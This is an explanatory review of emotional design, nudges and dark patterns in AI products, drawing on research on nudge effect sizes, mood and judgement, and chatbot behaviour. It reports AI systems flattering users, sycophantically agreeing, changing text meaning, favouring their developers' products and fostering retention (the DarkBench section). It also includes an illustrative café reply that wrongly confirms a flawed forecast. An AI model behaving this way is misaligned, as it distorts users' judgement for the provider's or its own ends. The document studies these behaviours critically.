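# Emotional design and nudging in AI interfaces: telling legitimate cues from manipulation

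## What are emotional design and nudging in an AI product?

Emotional design means shaping a product so that it evokes, expresses or responds to feelings. Nudging means arranging options so that people are more likely to pick a particular one, without taking the others away. Shops, cafeterias and websites used both long before AI products did. An AI assistant may open its answer with a compliment, sympathise with a user who has had a bad day, or close by offering one particular next step.

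Some companies openly pursue emotional design. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) note in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wants a "warm relationship" with users. Replika and Character.ai go further and sell companion apps, AI products for friendship, romance or emotional support. It is hard to tell when an emotional touch serves the user and when it works against the user's judgement. The terms for making this distinction come from psychology, economics and design.

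### Affect and affective design

Affect is feeling in the broad sense, covering emotions, moods, and simple liking or disliking. A commuter's bad mood after a late train is affect, and so is fondness for a particular mug. In *Affective User Interfaces*, a 2025 handbook chapter, Salah and El Ali extend the term to lasting traits such as personality, but the narrower sense is enough for AI products. Emotional design is also called affective design. A washing machine that plays a tune at the end of its cycle is an everyday example, since a buzzer would convey the same information. The tune is an emotional cue, a feature that conveys or evokes feeling.

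People and interfaces can both give emotional cues without feeling the emotion. Salah and El Ali point out that people learn to smile to signal approval whether or not they are happy, and that designers rely on this too. Their example is an interface that seems frightened because it flinches away from the user's touch.

Rosalind Picard, a researcher at MIT, named the computing side of the subject in *Affective Computing* (1997), defining the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". In a later article, *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010), Picard dated the definition to 1995 and recalled that people used to find the idea ludicrous. The book argued that emotion is not a luxury, because it plays a part in perception and ordinary decisions. Picard asks the reader to imagine waiting, with growing anger, for a colleague who is badly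 late. You may lash out if she strolls in looking carefree, but forgive her immediately if she arrives harried and apologetic, even though she is equally late in both cases. Picard set aside the question of how people feel about their computers and why those feelings change, which has become a large part of the subject with chatbots.

Donald Norman's *Emotional Design* (2004) sorts people's responses to a product into three levels. The visceral level is the first impression of its appearance. The behavioural level is the experience of using it. The reflective level is what the owner thinks afterwards, including what other people might infer from the product about the owner's taste. In a companion essay, also called *Emotional Design*, Norman describes tests of a handsome alarm clock sold at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. One tester came close to tears trying to work it and could not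 read the time, but she kept going back to it and said, "I'm dying to buy this."

She liked the clock for its looks and prestige, but she could see that it failed in use. An assistant's wrong answer can be pleasant and easy to read, with no sign of the mistake, so the user may discover it only months later.

### Choice architecture, nudges and dark patterns

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to a person who must choose. *Choice Architecture*, a chapter by Thaler and Sunstein (2012) with John Balz, explains it through an imaginary school cafeteria. The director of food services finds that children take more of whatever is at eye level, or at the beginning or end of the line. She could arrange the food for the children's good, for profit, to favor the supplier who offers the largest bribe, or at random, but she has to arrange it somehow. Similarly, a developer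 has to choose a tone for a chatbot, since even a clipped, factual reply has one, but doesn't have to add praise.

A nudge is a change in choice architecture (the setting in which people choose) that steers people predictably without removing options or greatly changing incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the word this meaning in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A text reminding someone of a doctor's appointment is one example. In *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018), Sunstein also counts warnings, GPS directions and default rules (what happens if a person does nothing), but excludes taxes, subsidies and fines because they change what a choice costs. Researchers still disagree about how large the effects of nudges are.

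The definition doesn't require a nudge to benefit the person being nudged. Thaler and Sunstein use software installers as an example. The same default, a pre-ticked box, can select "regular" installation, which helps users who would struggle with the custom one, or sign users up for promotional email, which helps the seller.

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices that serve the provider at the users' expense. "Deceptive pattern" now means much the same. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the name in a blog post, *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010), for designs that draw on a solid understanding of psychology rather than result from laziness or error, and that appear in legitimate products rather than scams. Brignull's first example was a low-cost airline that puts insurance in the customer's basket without asking. Many people would call that manipulation,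 meaning influence that is wrongful in how it works on a person's decision, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

A chatbot app has ordinary choice architecture, such as a preselected subscription plan or a row of suggested questions under each reply. The conversation has it too, because an assistant that ends its advice with "Shall I draft the loan application?" makes that next step easier than the others. Emotional cues and nudges overlap but are not the same. "Great choice!" beside the more expensive plan is both, while a cheerful greeting is only an emotional cue because it doesn't steer the user toward a particular option.

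### Confirmation bias, sycophancy and uncritical acceptance

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who already wants a certain car reads the glowing reviews closely and skims the complaints. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) stresses that people usually don't realize they are being selective. The car buyer believes they are doing research, unlike a lawyer who knowingly argues one side of a case.

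People can also show this bias when they have no personal stake. Nickerson describes a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested only triplets that fit that guess. If the real rule was "numbers increasing in size", all of those triplets fit it too, so the tests could not show that the guess was wrong.

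Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this is not warranted. Agreeing with a user who is correct is therefore not sycophancy. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) illustrates sycophancy with a chat about driverless cars. The assistant starts with a balanced view, but when the user calls the cars risky, it says the user is "absolutely right", praises their thoughtful perspective, and takes their side.

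Uncritical acceptance is taking an AI system's answer as true or good without the checking that the stakes call for. A traveller who books non-refundable flights relying only on what a chatbot said about visa rules has accepted its answer uncritically. Someone who relies on it for the year a film came out has not, because a mistake would matter very little. Uncritical acceptance is a behaviour, so it differs from the attitude Sun and Wang describe as "over-trusting" a model beyond its actual capabilities. People can accept an answer uncritically because they are rushed or tired, even if they don't have much trust in the system.

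### The cues in today's products

A user of current AI products may meet any of these:

- Wording and praise, such as "Great question" or "That sounds exhausting". The usual measure is warmth, the degree to which wording leads a user to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability.
- Emoji, which do some of the work of a facial expression.
- Voice and avatar. A spoken assistant can laugh, hesitate or soften its tone, and some companion apps supply a face and a body that the user can dress.
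- Simulated typing, for instance three pulsing dots or a short pause before a message. Language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's text, do produce it piece by piece, so some gradual appearance is real. The imitation of a person at a keyboard is an addition.
- Memory of past talks. An opening question about last week's job interview comes across as attentive. Memory also spares the user from explaining everything twice.
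- Claimed feelings, such as "I missed you" or "I'm proud of you".
- Notifications that invite the user back, sometimes in the voice of the character.
- Points and streaks. A streak counts the days in a row on which someone has used an app, and a missed day usually resets it to zero. Language-learning apps made it familiar.

Several of these are anthropomorphic cues, features that make software seem like a person. A robot vacuum cleaner with a name has one such cue, while a companion chatbot that appears to type, remembers you and says it misses you has many. Notifications and streaks mostly affect whether the user returns, whereas praise and tone affect the user's beliefs much more directly.

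### Why a chatbot differs from a web page

The designers of a web page write the words on a button and decide whether the insurance box is ticked in advance, and an inspector can take a screenshot of both. A chatbot's developer instead trains the model towards a certain manner, or gives it standing instructions to be friendly (a system prompt), and the model composes each sentence, including any compliments, for the conversation at hand. People who ask the same question may therefore get different compliments, or none.

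The cue also adapts to the person. Web pages can do this up to a point, usually by choosing among prepared versions. Sun and Wang observe that conversational agents lack stable internal states, so they can quickly shift tone and stance in response to what a user writes. A friend's approval is informative partly because the friend has settled opinions and sometimes withholds approval. Sun and Wang add that people rely more on wording when they communicate in text, with no face or voice to go by.

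Cues also differ in where they appear. On a shopping page, "Only 2 left!" stands next to the product description, and a shopper can read the description and ignore the cue. In a chatbot's reply, the praise and the information come in the same paragraph and the same voice. For example, "With planning this careful, you'll break even by month three" is both a compliment and a forecast.

### A café and four replies

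Suppose a user plans to open a café and believes that it will break even by the third month, meaning that its income will cover that month's costs. Rent, wages and other fixed bills come to $9,000 a month. The café opens 30 days a month, and each customer spends $5. The user expects 40 customers a day in the first month, 50 in the second, 60 in the third, and so on.

The user forgot to subtract the $1 of ingredients per customer listed in the plan, which made month three appear to cover its costs. Sixty customers a day bring in $9,000 that month, but after ingredients the café keeps $4 per customer, or $7,200, which is $1,800 too little. Month four falls $600 short. The café first covers its costs in month five, when 80 customers a day leave $9,600 after ingredients.

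The user pastes the plan into an assistant and asks whether three months sounds right. Like the questions Wason's volunteers asked, this one invites a yes. Here are four possible replies.

| | Accurate | Agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You've clearly put a lot of care into this, and I'm excited for you! The forecast leaves out ingredients, at $1 per customer. With those included, the café is $1,800 short in month three and breaks even in month five." | "You've clearly put a lot of care into this, and I'm excited for you! The forecast is right. Takings reach $9,000 in month three, which covers the monthly costs, so the café breaks even then." |
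| Neutral | "The forecast leaves out ingredients, at $1 per customer. With those included, the café is $1,800 short in month three and breaks even in month five." | "The forecast is right. Takings reach $9,000 in month three, which covers the monthly costs, so the café breaks even then." |

The two warm replies open with the same sentence, which contains a compliment and a claimed feeling. Without it, each matches the neutral reply below it word for word. The compliment is about the user's care, not the forecast. "What a brilliant plan!" would have been harder to classify because it is friendly but also makes a claim about the plan.

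Tone and content can therefore vary separately, and researchers make use of this. Sun and Wang built four versions of a chatbot by crossing demeanor (how it speaks, complimentary or neutral) with stance (what it says, either adapting to the user's opinion or keeping a balanced view). Their topic was driverless cars, about which reasonable people disagree. The café owner's question has an arithmetical answer, so the second contrast in that example is between accuracy and agreement. Ibrahim and Rocher's team rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. If the café owner is surer after reading the warm, agreeing reply, the cause may be the compliment, the confirmation, or the two together, and finding out which requires comparing all four replies.

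## How strongly do nudges and dark patterns steer people?

Some nudges change behaviour a lot, but many have almost no effect, which is one reason researchers have struggled to agree on an average effect. Designers of dark patterns use the same simple techniques.

### How the main nudges work

A default takes effect when people do nothing. Some never notice that they had a choice, some can't be bothered to change the setting, and others take the preselected option for a recommendation. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, cite a comparison of organ donor registration in European countries. Registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that count everyone as a donor unless they object than in those where people have to sign up. The countries differ in other ways too, so the default may not account for the whole gap.

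Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. A patient may feel better about an operation that 90 people in 100 survive than about one that kills 10 in 100. Social proof is information about what other people do. In a field experiment with more than 600,000 American households, letters comparing a household's energy use with that of similar neighbours cut consumption by an average of 2%. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that a short-term price rise of 11 to 20% would have about the same effect. Reminders help people who already mean to do something but forget.

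Friction is the effort an action takes. Designers can nudge people by removing friction, and sometimes by adding it, such as by requiring confirmation before a folder is deleted. Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. For example, a gym might let people join online in two minutes but accept cancellations only by post.

Defaults, social proof, reminders and framing can all be used as dark patterns. In Brignull's airline example, the default is insurance the customer didn't request. An invented message that 23 people are looking at the same hotel room exploits social proof. Reminders can become nagging, and framing can become confirm-shaming, in which the designer words the refusal so that choosing it feels foolish or unkind ("No thanks, I don't like saving money").

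### The dispute over the average nudge

To combine results from many studies, researchers here usually use Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). At a *d* of 0.43, the average nudged person does better than about 67% of the un-nudged group, compared with 50% at a *d* of zero.

Mertens and colleagues reported that average from 447 effects in 212 publications (the first published version gave 0.45). Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than changes to information or help with carrying out an intention. The effects varied widely, and the team estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

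Publication bias makes the average of published results too high, because researchers are more likely to write up a nudge that worked and journals are more likely to print it. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias and calculated that the true average might be 0.31 if it was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they kept 0.43 as their headline figure. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over many possible models of the bias and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. Because some studies contributed several results, they ran the analysis once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

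| Type of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (labels, social comparison) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (defaults, effort) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (reminders, commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than their analysis supports. With all the results included, the data were about equally likely whether or not the average effect was zero, so they don't show whether there is one. With only the most precise results, the data were roughly three times as likely if there was an effect, which Maier and colleagues call weak evidence. The evidence against information nudges is much stronger, since in both analyses the data were more than ten times as likely if the average effect was zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues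 (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They concluded that some nudges work under conditions nobody has identified yet, and named defaults as an exception to their pessimism.

Many nudges could work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog critique of both reanalyses, points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies a large number of harmful nudges that nobody published. Those nudges may exist, but it is also possible that most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot. The published results are compatible with both possibilities. The critique calculates that the nudges on the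 positive side of the curve have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average.

A more basic objection is that the studies are too different to average at all. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the studies with the most extreme results. The largest "reminder" effect came from an experiment that sent bedtime texts to teenagers. The texts made no difference to the 46 participants as a whole, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white participants, who did sleep longer. The largest food effect, a *d* of 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers who were served 50% more pasta ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who worked on the pasta study, replied that it had involved no nudging.

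A good way around publication bias is to study a set of trials that includes the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two large American nudge units, government teams that apply behavioural science to public services. Their 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people and mostly tested letters and emails, such as a city postcard encouraging people to fix up their homes. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points. In a comparison set of trials from academic journals, the reported average was 8.7 points.

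Sample size explains much of the gap. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that a typical group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government trials. With 484 people, a researcher can reliably detect only effects of about 6 percentage points or more. If disappointing results then go unpublished, the small studies that are published are largely the ones that found a big effect, sometimes by luck. In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

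Nudges could have larger effects than the 1.4 points suggest, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed a default, and government units can rarely change defaults anyway. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the most inclusive synthesis so far, a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far, so the average remains uncertain.

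It is reasonable to expect an increase of one or two percentage points from a reminder or a reworded letter, and more from a default or a real change in effort, though how much more depends on the case. Conti and colleagues also cite research finding that people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they were told about the nudge.

### Dark patterns on web pages

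Dark patterns come in enough varieties that researchers have spent a good deal of effort sorting them. Gray, Kou and colleagues, in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), proposed five strategies:

- nagging, or repeated interruption
- obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be
- sneaking, which hides or delays information
- interface interference, which gives some options an unfair prominence
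- forced action, which makes people do something extra to get what they came for

This scheme includes "toying with emotion" as a type of interface interference. It means using language, colour or style to evoke a feeling that pushes the user towards an action. Confirm-shaming is one example.

A year later, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues measured how common dark patterns are in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). Their crawler visited about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping sites, put items in the basket and went on to the checkout. Software grouped similar text, and the researchers read through the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about one site in nine. The most common was the low-stock message, with 632 cases, followed by the countdown timer, with 393. Confirm-shaming appeared 169 times.

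Not all of these were deceptive, since a shop may really have only two of an item left. But the researchers did find deception on 183 sites, such as a timer that ran out without ending the offer. The total is probably an undercount, because the crawler detected patterns in text and would have missed any that relied on colour or layout alone.

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared the definitions in 20 research papers and found no single feature that all dark patterns share. Their own scheme separates designs that change the set of choices, for instance by making one option much harder to reach than another, from designs that change the information people receive, by hiding it or creating false beliefs. The scheme also works fairly well for chatbots, since it doesn't depend on buttons.

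Dark patterns are common on the web, which suggests that they work but doesn't prove it, as Strahilevitz (2022) notes in the slides for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested whether they do in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They recruited large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census, and had them answer questions for about ten minutes. Participants then learned that they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection service, free at first and later charged monthly, which they could accept or decline. The service was fictitious, but participants believed that their own money was at stake.

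The control group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. The mild version labeled acceptance "recommended" and put the refusal on a second screen, where people had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added pages of information about identity theft that people could not skip immediately, then a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline. About 11% of the control group accepted, compared with 26% in the mild condition and 42% in the aggressive one. With dark patterns present, the price of the service made little difference.

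Aggressive tactics annoyed people. Mild ones provoked less anger, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account of the work, so a company could use them to more than double its sign-ups without much backlash. This seems the more worrying result for AI products, because a developer would have good reason to avoid anything that feels hostile.

The mild version combined confirm-shaming with other devices, so we can't tell how much the shaming contributed. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective. Loaded questions and claims that many others had signed up worked moderately well, and urging people to act now did not help. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) cites a similar finding on healthy eating, from a meta-analysis in which making healthy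 food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. Effort and concealment therefore appear to influence people more than emotional appeals do.

The dark patterns' increases of 15 and 31 percentage points are far larger than the nudge units' 1.4, though the figures come from different tasks and can't be compared directly. Part of the difference is that a postcard about home repairs works only if the reader decides to act on it, whereas a trick question can sign people up for a service they don't want.

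### What changes in conversation

A chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so it can answer a refusal with a new reason to reconsider. Unlike a decline button, it can also build a friendly relationship with the user before it asks for anything.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, made an early attempt to measure such behaviour across many models. They wrote example prompts by hand and had language models generate more in the same style, for a total of 660 prompts in six categories. They gave these to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three other model set-ups, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judged whether each reply contained the dark pattern.

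| Category | What counts | Typical prompt | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it | Correct the grammar of an opinion | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | A lonely user asks for company | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | Write an essay praising starvation diets | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Seeming to be a person | "Would you consider yourself to be an empathetic person?" | 35% |
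| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | Which chatbot is best? | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | Isn't the Earth flat? | 13% |

The average rate across all categories was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which Kran and colleagues suggest may reflect the developers' values and policies.

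Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so these percentages don't show how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use. Some categories also define dark patterns too broadly. An essay in favour of starvation diets is harmful, but a chatbot that writes one on request hasn't steered the user. User retention is the hardest category to judge, because a high score is evidence of warmth but only sometimes of exploitation. If someone who has had a terrible day asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while, a kind reply can count as a dark pattern even if it serves that person well.

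The low figure for sycophancy may be just as misleading. The sycophancy prompts concern conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which models have had plenty of training to disagree with. A prompt from a café owner with a plausible but mistaken forecast would be a harder test. The judging was also inconsistent in this category. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the Gemini judge's agreement with human annotators was only 0.27, and the GPT-4o judge's was 0.73.

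DarkBench also tested its 14 models without the system prompts that companies add to their products. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026. More importantly, the benchmark measures what a model writes, not whether anyone changes their mind or stays longer because of it.

Studies with human participants come closer to answering that question. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies of dark patterns and conversational AI, without a second reader to check the classifications. In one of those studies, Alberts and colleagues (2024) asked people about software that behaves socially. Participants complained of agents that played on their emotions, pressured them, mothered them or became passive-aggressive. Farewell appeals, the emotional messages some companion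 apps send when a user tries to leave, are similar. People who noticed such tactics reported discomfort and lost trust, much as Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens made people angry.

Presenting a message in conversation can also make it more credible, even without obvious pressure. In another study in Zinke-Wehlmann's review, participants found a news chatbot more trustworthy and persuasive than an equivalent static article, and they were significantly more likely to adopt a biased or malicious account when the chatbot presented it. This fits the worry that a responsive, helpful manner makes people less critical of the content, though a single study of news can't establish that for other subjects.

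Brignull's original dark patterns were deliberate, but intent is a less useful guide to whether a language model is manipulative. A developer who trains a model to keep people engaged may make it manipulative without intending to, and a model can also learn manipulation from text written by people who manipulate. Krauß and colleagues (2025), whose work Zinke-Wehlmann describes, used neutral prompts to ask language models to build websites. The sites consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as an obscured opt-out, and the models did not warn about it.

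Using an AI agent to browse does not reliably protect people from dark patterns. Ersoy and colleagues (2025) found that web agents, which click through sites on a user's behalf, were often misled by deceptive buttons and hidden consent settings. More capable agents were more vulnerable because they got further into the sites, where the dark patterns were.

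## What does a pleasant feeling do to a person's judgement?

People treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging, and they often can't tell where a feeling came from. Psychologists studied this long before chatbots, mostly by putting volunteers in a good or bad mood and then asking them about something unrelated. Some of the most famous results have failed to replicate in much larger studies, and others hold only under certain conditions.

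### Feelings as information

In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore look back on two experiments they ran in the early 1980s. They proposed that people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, and so can mistake a mood with some other cause for a reaction to the thing itself. If so, the mood should lose its influence once people attribute it to something irrelevant.

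In the first experiment, participants sat in a soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in great detail. Some had heard beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed, others had heard that it made people elated, and a control group had heard neither. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with life. Recalling a sad event lowered the ratings, but it had little effect on people who could blame the room for their mood. For happy moods, what people had heard about the room made no difference. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about pleasant feelings, the kind a cheerful assistant is likely to produce.

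In the second and much better known experiment, an interviewer phoned students at the University of Illinois on sunny or rainy days. Students reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

This result has not held up. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes two later analyses. In an Australian one with 90,000 observations, the weather made almost no difference. An American one with a million people found no effect, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days. The original effect was also implausibly large. At 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, it was bigger than the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse, which is about 1.5 points. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattributed mood and that the later ones never measured mood. Simonsohn accepts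 that the theory may still be right, but the sunny-day result is no longer good evidence for it.

A good mood can also lower a rating. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of mood and judgement, describes an experiment in which people spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their own housing, probably because they compared it with the room.

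Schwarz and Clore also distinguish moods from emotions. Anger is about something in particular, but a bad mood need not be, so moods are easier to misread. A single compliment from a chatbot has an obvious source, so a user may be able to discount it. The pleasant feeling from a long, friendly conversation is more like a mood and may be harder to discount.

### The affect heuristic

People who dislike nuclear power tend to rate it as both dangerous and not very useful, although these are separate questions. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues explained this by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by how much they like it overall. Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that time pressure strengthened the pattern. They then gave people information about only the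 risks or only the benefits, and people changed their judgements of the other too.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, before and after reading a short text. Reading that a technology was risky lowered its benefit ratings by about 1 point, and reading that it was safe raised them by 0.7. Reading about large benefits lowered the risk ratings by 0.6. Reading about small benefits was expected to raise them but did not.

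The replication confirms the pattern, but Efendic and colleagues stress that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling causes it. People may instead understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and keep their answers consistent. Similarly, when an assistant is enthusiastic about a business plan, the plan may seem safer because the user feels good, or because the user takes the enthusiasm as a favourable verdict.

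### Good moods and weak arguments

Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990), in *Mood and persuasion*, put people in a happy or sad mood and gave them a message that went against their opinion, with either strong or weak arguments. Sad participants changed their minds only if the arguments were strong, while happy participants found strong and weak arguments equally persuasive. The researchers had instead expected sad people to think less carefully, because trying to explain a bad mood would distract them.

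Telling happy participants to pay attention to the content removed this effect. In a second experiment, a distracting task made sad people insensitive to the quality of the arguments but did not affect happy people, which suggests that happy people had not been examining the arguments closely. The two experiments had 162 participants, all female students, according to the abstract of *Mood and persuasion*.

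The usual explanation is that a bad mood is a sign of trouble, so people look at the details, while a good mood is a sign that all is well, so they rely on what they already believe. *Affective Ingredients* (Gasper and Spencer, 2018) reviews many later studies, and a meta-analysis, that found the same difference in persuasion. It also describes important exceptions. Happy people examine a message closely if they enjoy thinking about it, and they seek out criticism if they need it to improve. They are less careful with a message when they trust its source.

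Some researchers instead explain the findings by proposing that a good mood encourages people to continue with whatever way of thinking they are already using, and a bad mood makes them doubt it. Most people skim by default, so happy people usually skim more. When researchers got participants to think about details beforehand, the usual results reversed, and happy people paid more attention to detail than sad people did. Gasper and Spencer question whether this contradicts the older explanation, since a habit of checking details is also something people bring with them. Under either explanation, a good mood does not always make people careless.

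### Are happy people more gullible?

*On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, by Joseph Forgas, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, summarises experiments from his own laboratory. In one, participants rated how meaningful they found nonsense such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity", which a website had assembled from random New Age vocabulary. Happy participants saw more meaning in it than neutral or sad participants did. They also read faster, remembered less, and were more confident.

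In another experiment, participants watched a film to change their mood and then judged videos of people denying a theft, half of whom were lying. Only the sad participants detected the lies better than chance. The happy and neutral groups both did poorly, which suggests that sadness helped, not that happiness hurt. The result is therefore weak evidence against cheerful AI assistants, since the realistic alternative is a plain assistant, not one that makes users sad.

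Other teams have had mixed results. In a preregistered student thesis with 368 British participants, Loughnan found that a happy mood made people worse at telling reliable headlines from unreliable ones and a sad mood made them better. But *Examining the effects of mood and emotional valence*, an experiment with 242 people in which researchers tried to convince participants that made-up events had happened to them, found that mood made no difference.

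The evidence on emotion and false news is harder to reconcile with Forgas's view. Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked some people to judge headlines by emotion and others by reason. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a later review, reports that the people who relied on emotion believed more false headlines. In a separate group of 409 people, strong emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant, was associated with more belief in false news. If negative feelings generally protected people from false news, those who felt bad should have believed less of it.

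Good moods can even reduce trust. Ohio State University's *People sometimes less trusting when in a good mood* (2010) describes five experiments in which students in a good mood trusted a stranger with trustworthy features more than students in a neutral mood did. When the stranger gave them reason for suspicion, a good mood could make them less trusting. The researcher Robert Lount gives the example of a professional who buys a new client a nice lunch, which could backfire if the client is already suspicious. A user who already suspects a chatbot of flattery may react the same way.

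### Easy to read, pleasant to look at

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in or recalls information. Schwarz and Clore describe experiments in which people recalled either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who recalled many thought themselves less assertive, even though they had come up with more evidence of it. Finding many examples is hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. When they could blame the difficulty on a distraction, those who recalled many examples thought themselves more assertive than those who recalled a few.

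How easy a statement is to read also affects whether it seems true. In an experiment that Forgas describes, people judged 30 obscure claims, such as that horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood. Half of the claims were true. Those printed in high contrast, which are easier to read, seemed truer, except to people in a bad mood. A chatbot's wrong answers are usually as easy to read as its right ones.

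Making text harder to read doesn't seem to make people think harder about trick maths problems. In a well-known experiment, students solved more of these problems when the font was difficult, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

Attractive design can similarly influence how well people think a product works. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, had people use a simulated cash machine. Its appearance affected how usable they thought it was, even after they had tried it, while its actual usability did not. Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) got nearly the reverse result in *Is beautiful really usable?*, with 80 people and four versions of an online shop. Beauty did not affect perceived usability, but people who struggled with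 a badly organised shop also found it uglier. The versions differed greatly in usability, and an attractive design probably stops making a product seem more usable once the product has frustrated people enough, but a mistake in a chatbot's answer doesn't frustrate people who haven't noticed it.

### Flattery from a computer

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people treat computers and television like real people and places. They began with preschool children who thought that popcorn on a television screen would spill if someone turned the set upside down. Adults know better, but Clifford Nass and colleagues found that they were polite to computers. People rated a computer they had just used more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on paper or on another computer across the room.

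Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether flattery works too. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed was a sincere evaluation of their work, praise they knew had nothing to do with its quality, or generic feedback.

The flattered participants felt better than the generic group, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses resembled those of people who thought the praise was sincere. This is some evidence against the idea that people discount a feeling once they know its source is irrelevant, although it fits the first mood experiment, where an alternative explanation made no difference to happy people. With about 14 people in each group, the study is too small to show that sincere and empty praise work equally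 well. It also didn't test whether flattery made people accept the computer's mistakes.

The flattery result has only partly been replicated. *Experience as a moderator of the media equation* (Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, 2004) describes a similar experiment with 158 students. Flattery worked on those with a lot of computer experience but not on those with little, the opposite of what one would expect if people fell for it out of naivety.

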